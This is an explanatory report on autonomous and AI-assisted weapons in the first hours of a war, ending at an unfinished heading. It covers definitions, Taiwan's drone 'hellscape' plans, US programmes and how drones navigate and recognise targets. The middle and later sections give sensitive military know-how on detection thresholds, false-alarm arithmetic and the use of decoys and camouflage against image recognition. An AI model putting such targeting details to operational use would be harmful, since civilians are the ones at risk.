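# Autonomous and AI-enabled weapons on the first day of a war

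## What are day-one weapons, and what does autonomy mean in them?

Day-one systems are weapons and military software that armed forces want in place and usable when a war starts. A recent example of such a start is 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Day-one systems include air-defence batteries that can fire within seconds of an alarm, stocks of cheap drones near a likely front, and software that helps military staff choose what to strike first. Many of these systems automate some part of finding and attacking a target, and some can carry out a whole attack once a person has switched them on. Governments have argued for more than a decade about how much of an attack should be automated.

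"Day one" describes a weapon's readiness. An anti-ship missile loaded on a truck behind the beach is a day-one system, but the same missile in a depot, a week's work away from its launcher, is not. The nearest official term is "fielding". The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main American policy document on the subject, uses it to mean making a weapon available for operational use, but a fielded weapon can still lack ammunition or a trained crew. "Day one" is not a legal class either, and two day-one systems may have only their readiness in common. The legal questions depend on what a weapon can do and how people use it.

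### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind is the automated defence around a base, a ship or a city. Radar detects an incoming missile, a computer works out where it is heading, and the system launches an interceptor, sometimes with only seconds to spare. The U.S. Department of Defense exempts local defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks" (attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one) from the senior review that most autonomous weapons need. The exemption applies only if an operator supervises the defences and they fire at objects rather than people.

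Massed drones are newer. Military planners call them "attritable", meaning cheap and numerous enough that losing them in combat is acceptable. A force can send them at airfields and radars in the first hour, or keep them near a strait or a beach so that nothing can cross it safely. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a command for autonomous and robotic systems on 30 September 2026, which The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes as part of a shift away from costly conventional platforms. Not all drones are autonomous, though. The pilot of a remotely operated drone may make every decision about targets and force, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

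Decision-support software gathers data and proposes targets or plans for people to approve. The software is not itself a weapon system, so the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems does not cover it. A military staff could let software assemble its entire target list and still have no autonomous weapons. Some of this software makes no recommendations. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) give the example of AI that merges many sensor feeds into one picture for a commander. They concede that it still influences the commander's decisions, as does any other information the commander receives.

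### One ship, step by step

The targeting cycle is the sequence of finding, identifying, approving and attacking a target, then assessing the result. For example, a ship might approach a defended coast at night in the first hours of a war.

A coastal radar picks it up as a dot with a speed and a heading. Machines have done this part for decades.

Someone then has to identify the dot. Merchant ships normally broadcast their name and position by radio, but this one is silent, so it could be a warship or a merchant ship with a broken transmitter. A drone with a camera flies out to it. Automatic target recognition, software that classifies objects in sensor data as targets or non-targets, compares the ship's outline with examples it has learned and labels it "landing ship", with a score of 95 percent. The score measures how well the image fits those examples, not whether the ship is full of soldiers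 or of people fleeing the war.

Once the ship has been identified, an officer must decide whether to approve the attack. The law of war requires the attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The officer has to ask who else is near the ship, and whether the government has permitted attacks on ships at all. Software can help by listing nearby vessels and picking the best-placed launcher. It can also attack without an officer's decision on this ship if it has already been given an instruction such as "attack any landing ship inside this box before dawn". Most of the argument about autonomous weapons is about letting officers approve attacks on a type of target in advance instead of judging each target.

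The missile flies out, switches on its seeker and homes in on the ship, which guided missiles have also done for decades. Finally, a person, or a program that compares images from before and after the strike, assesses whether the ship is sinking or turning away. If that assessment is wrong, the attacker may fire a second missile at a wreck or at the boats picking up survivors.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous, and the loop

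According to Hepworth and colleagues, the most commonly cited definition is the U.S. Department of Defense's, which calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version of the department's directive had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the revision dropped "human", but the change is smaller than it looks because the department now defines an operator as a person.

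A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. The department lets the machine find, track and identify candidates, bring them to the operator's attention, put the chosen ones in order, time the shot and guide the missile to its target. The weapon is semi-autonomous if the officer picks out a particular ship, but autonomous if she orders an attack on any landing ship in the box, even though a person gave the order and drew the box. In the second case, she may not know which ship it will hit, or when. A person can also select a specific group, such as a particular flotilla, but choosing a general class of target, such as a model of tank, does not count as selection.

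This distinction is less clear for missiles that look for their target only after launch. The department counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. Those tactics will probably work on an empty sea, but they may well fail in a shipping lane, and the missile would then be selecting among ships while still classed as semi-autonomous.

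Specialists also describe a human as in, on or out of the loop, meaning the targeting cycle. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person supervises and can stop an attack if there is time, but the system does not wait for permission. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. The department's "operator-supervised" weapons have a human on the loop, but it still counts them as autonomous because the operator can stop an attack but does not start it.

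American policy does not require a "human in the loop", though many people believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase had never appeared in the Defense Department's policy. The 2023 directive doesn't use it either. It requires that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the word "appropriate" leaves a good deal of room for interpretation.

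Autonomy comes in degrees and applies to particular functions. A drone that navigates by itself while a person chooses its target is autonomous in flight but semi-autonomous as a weapon. In news reports about "autonomous drones", it is often unclear whether the drones only fly themselves or also choose their targets.

### Why states disagree about the definition

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) finds that the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share the same core idea of an autonomous weapon, one that selects and engages targets by itself. The complaint that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, which is the starting point of *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), is therefore a little overstated. The disagreement is about what to add to the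 core idea, because a definition decides which weapons a future treaty would cover.

The broad definition includes a lot of old equipment, such as missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar emissions, and even landmines. The US directive has a separate clause that excludes mines. A government that accepted the broad definition and then a strict treaty could unintentionally restrict the defences around its own bases.

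A narrow definition avoids that problem, but sometimes it is so narrow that no existing weapon meets it. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said in the same document that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood think the ministry wrote the definition to suit that statement, and it is hard to read it any other way. The ministry has since softened the definition. Hepworth and colleagues make a similar complaint about China, which supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018 but tied its support to criteria that they consider technologically and logically implausible.

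Some scholars also prefer a narrow definition, for better reasons. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that if a weapon can rewrite its own rules, nobody could test it well enough to field it lawfully. They argue that the definition therefore decides the debate in advance, because any weapon that met it would have to be banned. But the 2022 definition doesn't require a weapon to be able to rewrite its rules, and a missile that switches from cruising to homing has arguably changed an internal state already.

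The text agreed at the United Nations mostly takes the broad view. In September 2026 the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, agreed on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons. As Lundgren and Wood report it, the term covers any system that can identify, choose and attack a target with deadly results without its operator stepping in. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said before the adoption that a system should be judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. Much as the Americans do, he distinguished a formation that people have selected from a class of targets within which the system chooses. Lundgren and Wood find the wording far too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can fall on a town and kill people. By that reasoning,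 an ordinary air-defence battery that can fire without an operator's approval is a lethal autonomous weapon.

States could accept this partly because the text is not binding. Turkey said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations. A week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. In November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports, left open whether it will be legally binding.

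### What is different about the first day

These definitions apply whenever a force uses the weapon, but how well the weapon works depends on the timing. Recognition software learns from recordings, which before a war come from patrols, exercises and simulations. Armed forces hold back some radar settings and tactics in peacetime so that nobody can record them. As a result, the conditions of use differ from the conditions of training and testing, a problem engineers call distribution shift. The U.S. Department of Defense wants autonomous weapons to work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", but testers have to guess what those countermeasures will be on the first day of a war.

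Civilian traffic makes this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 landing ships and 95 civilian ships are off the coast on the first night, and that the recognition software identifies each kind correctly 95 percent of the time. On average it will flag 4.75 landing ships and 4.75 civilian ones, so half of its alarms are false. A month later, most merchant captains have learned to stay away, and only 5 civilian ships remain beside the 5 landing ships. The same software now flags an average of 4.75 landing ships and 0.25 civilian ones, so 95 percent of its alarms are correct.

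Target lists can go out of date. Staffs prepare them in peacetime, sometimes years ahead, because a headquarters or a fuel depot does not move, but its use can change. If the army leaves a building and a clinic rents it, the building stays on the list as a military target until somebody reviews the entry.

Electronic warfare means jamming or deceiving radio links, radar and satellite navigation, and both sides have good reason to use it early. The U.S. Department of Defense counts jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure that designers must plan for. It also requires that a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area either break off or get further input from an operator. If the radio link is jammed, the weapon cannot get that input and can only break off. A commander who was counting on those drones in the first hour will be tempted by ones that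 need no link.

Political leaders may still be deciding how far to go. They may want one limited strike, followed by talks. They may permit an attack on ships at six in the morning and want to stop it by noon. A crew with a working radio can receive the new order, but a drone sent out at six to search for twelve hours can't if it has no working communications link.

In a long war, people correct much of this from week to week. Crews bring back recordings of what went wrong, engineers retrain the software or change frequencies, and the process repeats as the enemy adapts. The U.S. Department of Defense plans for such corrections by requiring officials to verify, before fielding an autonomous weapon, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears in later operations. The rule is sensible, but it does little to protect people from the first mistake.

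The contrast has exceptions. The side that starts a war chooses the hour, so it can check its target list the evening before, while the defender has to use whatever systems are switched on when the attack comes. Some wars also start after earlier fighting between the same countries. Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran in June 2025, so in February 2026 all three had experience of one another's missiles and air defences from eight months earlier, far more than most countries would have at the start of a war.

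## What are these weapons expected to do when a war begins?

A country that expects a stronger neighbour to attack has a problem of timing. Its reservists need days to report and its allies may need weeks to arrive, while the attacker chooses the hour and has everything ready. Planners therefore want weapons already in place that can slow an invasion until larger forces get there. Strategists call the wider policy denial, which means persuading the other side that an attack would fail. (The alternative is to threaten punishment afterwards.)

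Cheap drones suit the job because a defender can afford to launch many at once. A warship carries a limited number of interceptor missiles, and once it has fired them at drones, it can't stop much else. Drones that can finish an attack by themselves also stay useful after the enemy jams their radio links. The most detailed version of this argument is about the Taiwan Strait.

### The "hellscape" plan

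China claims Taiwan as its territory and hasn't ruled out taking it by force. In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said that if China invaded he would turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape". *Hellscape for Taiwan* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, credits him with coining the term, but Easton's *Crossing a Hellscape* (2026) dates his command's first use of it to August 2023. Paparo wanted drones to make the invaders "utterly miserable" and "buy time" for other forces, which would still have to win the war.

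CNAS proposes that Taiwan carry out the plan instead, with the more ambitious goal of defeating the landing even if no Americans come. Its main reason is distance. Unless American troops are stationed on the island, their drones have to fly in from far away, and drones with that much range cost more, so there are fewer of them. Taiwanese soldiers can launch small, cheap drones from behind the beach.

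The plan for defending Taiwan assumes that China would open with missiles and air raids that Taiwan mostly couldn't stop, so it calls for Taiwan's forces to hide, scatter and save their drones for the invasion fleet's crossing. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, estimates that China has about a thousand short-range ballistic missiles on its side of the strait, with a flight time of eight minutes. Drones stored in a known warehouse might not survive the first morning. Taiwan would need to have them spread around the island on day one, even if most don't fly until the invasion fleet sails.

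CNAS divides the approach to Taiwan's coast into four zones. From 80 km to 40 km out, long-range attack drones, drone boats and underwater drones damage ships and make them fire interceptors. From 40 km to 5 km, sea mines slow the landing craft and push them into lanes where more drones attack. A landing craft at 15 knots crosses the last 5 km in about 11 minutes, while soldiers on the shore can see it and steer small drones into it. The fourth zone is the beach, where the small drones keep attacking the troops after they land. All of this depends on Taiwan's air defences, because Chinese aircraft would find the launch crews if they could circle freely over the island.

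The drones need the most autonomy in the outer zone. Crews would need live tracks on individual ships and long-range links to their drones to pick the troop carriers out of a crowded fleet, and Taiwan can't count on having either. The planners would therefore send in drones programmed to attack any ship they encounter in the zone, which makes them autonomous weapons under the American definition.

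That works if every ship in the zone is part of the invasion. This would probably be true after days of bombardment, since few merchant captains would sail into the strait. It's less likely if the invasion grows out of a blockade or a large exercise while trade is still moving. China also plans to carry troops on civilian ferries, and the Belfer Center counts at least 63 that were available by 2019. A simple radar seeker can't tell whether a ferry is carrying soldiers or ordinary passengers.

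### How many drones get through?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Taiwan launches 1,000 drones, that 30 percent survive the defences, and that 20 percent of the survivors hit a ship:

1,000 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 60 hits

If China improves its jamming and halves the survival rate to 15 percent, Taiwan gets 30 hits for the same money.

Saturation works because a larger share of the drones survives when more arrive together, but this sum treats that share as fixed. Suppose the fleet can shoot down 700 drones before it runs out of missiles. If 1,000 arrive together, 300 survive, which again gives 60 hits. If 1,400 arrive together, 700 survive and score 140 hits, so 40 percent more drones produce more than twice as many hits. But if 500 come tonight and 500 tomorrow, and fresh ships relieve the empty ones in between, the fleet can shoot down all 1,000. Greater numbers therefore help only when the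 drones arrive together, which is harder to coordinate without radio links.

Nobody outside the Chinese navy knows the real threshold, but the Belfer Center's figures give a rough idea. China has 25 Luyang III destroyers with 64 launch cells each and eight Renhai cruisers with 112 each, or about 2,500 cells in total. Some of those cells hold anti-ship and land-attack missiles instead of interceptors, and not all of the ships would be in the strait. But the fleet also has guns, as well as jammers, which don't run out of ammunition.

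CNAS estimates what a single raid in the outer zone would achieve with 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles. For each drone it multiplies four guesses: a 50 percent chance that the drone works, 50 percent that it gets through and hits, 50 percent that it hits a ship that nothing else has hit, and 20 percent that the hit disables the ship. The 100 drones would then disable 2.5 ships. For the missiles, the same four guesses are 90, 50, 50 and 70 percent, so the 50 missiles would disable nearly eight. Together they would disable about ten ships, about three-quarters of them by missile. The opposing navy has more than 140 large surface warships, so Taiwan would have to repeat the raid many times.

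Drones may be more useful than a calculation that counts each weapon separately can show. Keating, in *Mass Drones to Save Missiles*, argues that their main use in the Pacific is to help the expensive weapons get through. A captain facing a raid of both drones and missiles has to use interceptors on the slow drones or save them for the missiles and let drones hit the ship. A Harpoon's 50 percent chance of getting through might be much lower without the drones beside it.

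Distance changes the result more than any of these percentages. Keating thinks drones in the Pacific need a range of nearly 2,000 nautical miles (about 3,700 km) to be much use, or at least 100 nautical miles if an ally near the fighting lets the Americans launch from its territory. At 200 km/h, a drone needs more than 18 hours to fly 2,000 nautical miles. A ship at 15 knots moves about 500 km in that time, so the drone has to search a large area or get new directions by a radio link that may be jammed. A drone launched 80 km away arrives in 24 minutes, when the ship has moved 11 km. An allied government that refuses launch permission in the first week can therefore prevent the Americans from using most of their short-range drones.

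Stocks matter as much. A force that launches 1,000 drones a night needs 30,000 for a month, and a blockaded island can't import them. The effect of weather is harder to quantify. An invasion fleet needs a fairly calm sea to cross and land troops, and small drones can fly on those days too, which helps the defender. But low cloud or fog can blind a drone's camera without stopping a ship.

### Taiwan's orders and factories

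Taiwan's government wants to buy drones on the scale that the "hellscape" concept needs. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan* describes a proposed special budget of about US$40 billion for 2026 to 2033, with more than 200,000 aerial drones and over 1,000 drone boats. LB.ua's *NYT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of New York Times reporting, gives a similar total and adds a production target of 100,000 drones a month by 2030. Taiwan's military has also set up a coastal combat command to bring drones, mobile missiles and artillery together. In *Taiwan needs a ‘hornet’s nest’ of drones to deter conflict* (2026), Blanchard reported that an American diplomat had publicly encouraged Taiwan to arm itself this way.

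The funding is less certain than the plans. In May 2026 the opposition, which controls Taiwan's legislature, passed the special budget without the drones. According to Kessler's *Can Taiwan Build Drones?*, it passed a separate bill at the end of August that makes the government request drone funding every year. Opposition leaders say they aren't against drones but object to a large fund with less oversight than normal spending. They also suspect that the government would steer contracts to its friends. A company deciding whether to build a factory now has one year of orders to plan around instead of six.

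Taiwan would have to make far more drones in any case. An estimate from before the budget fight put its capacity at 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year. At the higher rate, making 200,000 would take twenty years, and making 100,000 a month would require 120 times the output. CNAS attributes the low output to dependence on American technology and to high costs, which come from having to avoid Chinese parts. The industry is growing, and LB.ua reports drone exports of $115 million in the first three months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. But exported drones won't be on the island when a war starts. Kessler concludes that Taiwan's most realistic role is to make parts for other countries' drones, which would be good business but would do little to fill its own stores.

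Taiwan's training is also behind. In the annual Han Kuang exercises, its troops practise using drones to scout and to fight other drones, and CNAS complains that the military still thinks of drones in these traditional ways. Sending hundreds of drones at a fleet from several directions within a few minutes is a different skill, and Taiwan, unlike Ukraine, has had no recent war to learn it in.

### China's answer, and NATO's border

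A Chinese defence ministry spokesman said that Americans who advocated the hellscape idea "should prepare to burn in hell". Easton, who read what Chinese military experts write about it, finds that many of them take it seriously and agree that large numbers of cheap drones are one key to future war. They propose lasers on ships, better electronic warfare and intelligence, and attacks on American supply lines. Lasers would exploit the weakest part of the argument for saturating defences with drones, because a laser can keep firing for as long as it has power. Cutting supply lines would keep drones from reaching the fight, so China would not have to shoot them down.

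China is also building drones for the attack. Paparo told a Senate hearing during the Iran war that China wants a drone force to lead an assault, according to 聯合新聞網's *美印太司令：中國有意打造無人機部隊 作為進攻先鋒*, a Taiwanese news report. He still thought that cheap, expendable munitions favour the defender, provided the defender has them in large numbers, keeps them supplied, and uses AI tools to direct them faster than the opponent can respond. But Chinese drones could also exhaust Taiwan's air-defence missiles, which protect the launch crews on the shore, before the fleet sails. China also has the larger drone industry and lower costs, so the Belfer Center worries that an arms race in these weapons could favour Beijing.

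The Belfer Center considers a Chinese blockade of Taiwan more likely than an invasion, with coast guard ships stopping and inspecting merchant vessels. It doubts that an American president would use fully autonomous weapons against a blockade. Each side would be trying to make the other back down without starting a war, and leaders would want to decide for themselves when a Chinese ship had gone too far. Drones could still watch the blockade or escort tankers under human direction. Taiwan would need different tools for a blockade, although supporters of the hellscape plan can fairly reply that pushing China from an invasion to a blockade would already be a success.

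NATO has a similar timing problem on land, because the forces stationed near Russia in the Baltic states are small and reinforcements have to come a long way. In July 2025 General Christopher Donahue, the commander of the US Army in Europe and Africa, announced an "Eastern Flank Deterrence Line" that would start in the Baltic states and connect the allies' sensors, launchers and software. Basing is easier there than in the Pacific because the defenders are already on their own side of the border and short-range drones are enough. Finding targets may be harder, because an armoured column, unlike a ship on open water, can hide in forests and towns and bring its jammers along by road.

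### From Replicator to a new command

The American programme for these weapons began in August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator initiative. She promised to field several thousand autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months. She had good reason to hurry. The Belfer Center cites war games in which the United States runs out of long-range munitions in the first week of a war over Taiwan. One of the most useful of these munitions, the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, costs $3 million and takes two years to build.

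By late 2024 the Pentagon had given Replicator contracts to more than 30 companies, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry. It kept much of the list of purchases secret. The purchases it made public included the Switchblade 600, a small drone that carries a warhead into the target, and the Altius-600, which can scout, jam or, in one version, attack. In September 2024 a second phase, Replicator 2, turned to defence against small drones.

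The deadline for Replicator's first phase passed in August 2025. The Pentagon did not publish a full count of deliveries, but press reports put the number in the hundreds, well short of the promised thousands. The department moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under the command that runs American special forces. Through Replicator, the Pentagon showed that it could buy from new suppliers faster than usual. But the shortfall is a serious problem for the saturation argument, because a few hundred drones might all be shot down in a single raid.

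At the start of July 2026, Hegseth ordered a further reorganisation that put unmanned systems under a single manager (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). His Autonomous Warfare Command followed three months later. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a headquarters under a four-star officer that will buy drones and help units use them. Its operators and engineers will work together so that designs change quickly. Hegseth presented this as the lesson of Ukraine, where the ability to adapt has mattered more than any one type of drone. That ability helps less on the first day of a war, before anyone has seen how the enemy fights.

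The Autonomous Warfare Command is mostly still a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November 2026 that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operational capability, meaning a first working version. The Pentagon has until 7 January 2027 to send the president its choice of commander. A new command of this type needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't provide it. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has told his forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, which is an internal benchmark and not a prediction of war. The Americans have been worrying about that year, but they plan to have a first version of the command only near the end of it.

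### LUCAS, the first one used

The clearest test in combat so far involves the LUCAS drone (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System). SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, built it by copying the Shahed-136, the Iranian one-way attack drone that Russia has fired at Ukraine in large numbers. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, set up a unit for these drones in December 2025. CENTCOM's *U.S. Navy in Middle East Employs Attack Drone at Sea* (2025) records a launch from a warship on 16 December.

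The unit first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, the opening day of the war with Iran, launching the drones from the ground. Central Command's announcement that day, reproduced in The War Zone's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat* (2026), claims the first use of one-way attack drones "in history". The claim should be limited to long-range drones, as it is in DefenseScoop, because American troops had already fired the much smaller Switchblade in Afghanistan.

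Reports conflict about how autonomous LUCAS is. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, says it has "autonomous AI flight controls and swarm coordination". Defence Industry Europe's *Historic first* compares it to the Shahed family, simple drones that follow a route programmed before launch. Central Command's announcement doesn't settle the matter. Even if DroneXL is right, it describes autonomy only in flight, and no public evidence shows that a LUCAS drone selected its own target in Iran. If crews gave each drone the coordinates of a building, as they would with a Shahed, it was a semi-autonomous weapon.

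The price of LUCAS does support the argument about cost. UNITED24 Media reports that a Central Command spokesman put it at about $35,000 per drone. At that price, the 100 drones in the CNAS raid would cost $3.5 million, or $1.4 million for each ship they disable. The 50 Harpoons cost about $1.4 million apiece, which comes to almost $9 million per ship. The drones are much cheaper per ship if the think tank's guesses are right and Taiwan can buy them at the American price.

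The combat record can't confirm those guesses. The same spokesman told DefenseScoop that LUCAS was part of the first wave of strikes but declined to say how many the unit had fired. Without that number, outsiders can't work out what share got through or hit their targets. Hitting a building at known coordinates is also much easier than finding a moving ship among decoys and jammers.

The Belfer Center classes the Switchblade, another drone already in service, as probably semi-autonomous, because operators program its targets in advance and can call off an attack while they still have a link to it. Around the end of 2024, the center judged that the fully autonomous weapons envisaged for Taiwan's defence were at least five years away. The obstacles it listed included batteries, onboard computing, and a lack of recordings from anything resembling a Chinese invasion. It also said that jamming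 and false navigation signals had made drones in Ukraine less effective since the late summer of 2024, and took this as a reason to want full autonomy sooner. AI has improved a great deal since then, so five years may prove too long, but better software doesn't fix the lack of recordings.

CNAS is more optimistic, largely because it proposes a much simpler weapon. The Belfer Center has in mind a machine that can tell ships apart and apply the laws of war and its government's orders without help. The drones in the outer zone of the hellscape need only reach the right patch of sea, switch on a small radar and fly at whatever ship it finds. Taiwan could probably have such drones much sooner, but only if it accepts that they won't distinguish a troopship from any other vessel in the zone.

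## How does a weapon find and attack a target without a radio link?

Most drones over Ukraine still have a pilot, who needs a link to the drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) counts three to six people behind one small attack drone, including someone to watch the sensor feeds and a commander who approves the attack. Jamming can cut all of them off from the drone at once. One remedy is to control the drone through an optical fibre that trails behind it. Jammers can't affect the fibre, but its weight leaves less capacity for explosives. The other remedy is to move some of the crew's work into onboard software.

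Finding and attacking a target involves navigating, searching, recognising objects, choosing one and steering into it. Two drones with "AI" may automate different steps.

### Navigation and search

A drone that has lost its satellite signal can estimate its position from its speed, its heading and the time since launch, but small errors add up. A two-degree error in heading puts it about 1.4 km off course after 40 km. It needs landmarks to correct its position. Russia's V2U, a small attack drone, compares live camera images with terrain photographs its crew loaded beforehand, as Kohanets reports in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*.

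Before launch, a person chooses the destination and loads the photographs. In flight, the software works out where the drone is and corrects its course. This navigation method does not select targets. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* warns that computer vision can be unreliable where fighting has changed the terrain. Open sea has no landmarks, which is a problem for the drones that Taiwan's planners want to send 80 km out.

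Once the drone reaches its search area, the software starts looking for targets. A person has already set the area's boundaries, and usually a time limit or the amount of fuel. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, in a Ukrainian attack two years ago, about ten drones called "Terminators" flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in roughly ten minutes, then switched to finding and hitting targets by themselves.

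The boundaries are probably the most useful control people keep over such a weapon. If the area contains only enemy troops, recognition mistakes matter much less. But vehicles and people move, and nobody can redraw the boundaries for a drone that has no radio link.

### Recognition and false alarms

Engineers train recognition software on thousands of labelled pictures until it usually labels new pictures correctly. In flight, the software draws a box around each object in the camera image and gives it a label and a confidence score. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available program of this kind, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. People set the categories, the training pictures and the minimum score an object needs to count as a target, and the software determines which objects reach that score.

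The threshold affects how many mistakes the weapon makes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drones search an area with 10,000 objects in it, including trucks, tractors, sheds and parked cars, and that 200 of these are valid targets. The software detects 95 percent of the targets and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of everything else:

200 × 0.95 = 190 correct alerts

9,800 × 0.02 = 196 false alerts

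Slightly more than half of the alerts are wrong, even though both rates seem respectable, because harmless objects far outnumber targets, as with the merchant ships off the invaded coast. If engineers can cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent, the software raises only about 10 false alerts, and about 95 percent of its alerts are right.

A crew with a video link can look at the picture, see that an alert was triggered by a tractor, and dismiss it within a few seconds. A drone without a link may attack the tractor, so its share of correct attacks is roughly its share of correct alerts.

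Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the software also misses more real targets that are unclear in the image, such as a truck half under a tree. If the stricter setting cuts detection to 70 percent, the software raises 140 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, and misses 60 targets. A commander who is short of time might reasonably want a different setting from one who is worried about a nearby village, but both have to choose before launch. Reducing both false alarms and missed targets requires better training pictures, cameras or software.

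Any quoted false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as per picture or per object. A camera takes many pictures a second, so a rate of 0.1 percent per picture is much worse than 0.1 percent per object. At 0.1 percent per picture, if the errors were independent, 100 pictures of the same tractor would produce at least one false alarm 9.5 percent of the time. Engineers can require several matching pictures in a row before an attack, but this helps less than it would if the errors were independent, because a tractor that looks like a rocket launcher in one picture will probably look like one in the next.

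Public accounts of Russian and Ukrainian drones give plenty of prices, ranges and chip names, but not these rates. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026) mentions success rates "as high as 95%" for AI-assisted Ukrainian interceptor drones. That figure is for shooting down drones in the open sky, where there are far fewer things to mistake for the target than on a road.

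### Decoys and camouflage

Camouflage lowers the detection rate. If nets and paint cut detection from 95 percent to 50 percent, the better software in the calculation above would find 100 of the 200 targets and miss the other 100. With its false-alarm rate still at 0.1 percent, it would also raise about 10 false alerts, so about 91 percent of its attacks would be against real targets.

Decoys add wrong alerts. If the defenders put out 200 dummy vehicles and the software mistakes 80 percent of them for real ones, it produces 160 more wrong alerts, and only 53 percent of its alerts are right. With both camouflage and decoys, 37 percent are right. Raising the alert threshold filters out few good dummies, because they score about as high as real vehicles.

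A drone that hits a plywood tank in an empty field wastes a warhead but probably harms nobody. Camouflage may be more dangerous for civilians, because engineers who see their drones missing targets will be tempted to lower the software's detection threshold. If that brings detection back up to 80 percent but raises false alarms to 3 percent, the software picks out 160 of 200 targets, along with 294 of 9,800 other objects.

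In the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. If the sheeting fools one drone, it is likely to fool every drone with the same software, but this may last only until Russian engineers add pictures of tanks screened this way to their training set.

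Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (2026) warns that an enemy could use deception to corrupt what weapons learn after deployment. Most AI systems don't learn this way, and people retrain them between missions instead. CSIS describes a Russian product, Mushtra-E, that automates this retraining with recordings from the user's own drones.

### Choosing a target and steering into it

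Several objects may pass the threshold at once, so engineers also write a rule that the software uses to choose among them, such as picking the highest score, the nearest object, or fuel trucks before cars. A weapon that makes this choice by itself is autonomous under the American definition. Most drones with AI in Ukraine leave the choice to an operator. Ukrainian systems typically don't find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

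The Molniya, a cheap Russian drone built from foam and plywood, uses the more common arrangement. The operator marks a target in the video image. The onboard computer then tracks that patch of the image by its contrast and movement, and keeps steering towards it if the link fails. It doesn't identify whether the object is a tank or a bus. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025, so Russia already uses this limited autonomy on a large scale.

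Ukraine has a similar module that guides a drone over the last 500 metres, writes Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, in Salon. At 100 km/h, that takes 18 seconds. In November 2025, a Ukrainian drone with AI-assisted guidance hit what was probably a Russian tank after the drone had lost its radio link. The operator had already selected the tank, so the drone was operating as a semi-autonomous weapon, as its designers intended. But if the tank had driven behind a house in those last seconds and the software had switched to a passing car, nobody could have corrected it.

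Some claims of autonomy are about this final stage. In an announcement that Censor.NET published as *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said a new interceptor automated 95 percent of the work of shooting down a Shahed attack drone. He also said that an operator selects the target and orders the strike. The remaining 5 percent therefore includes the decision to attack.

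### Drones that work as a group

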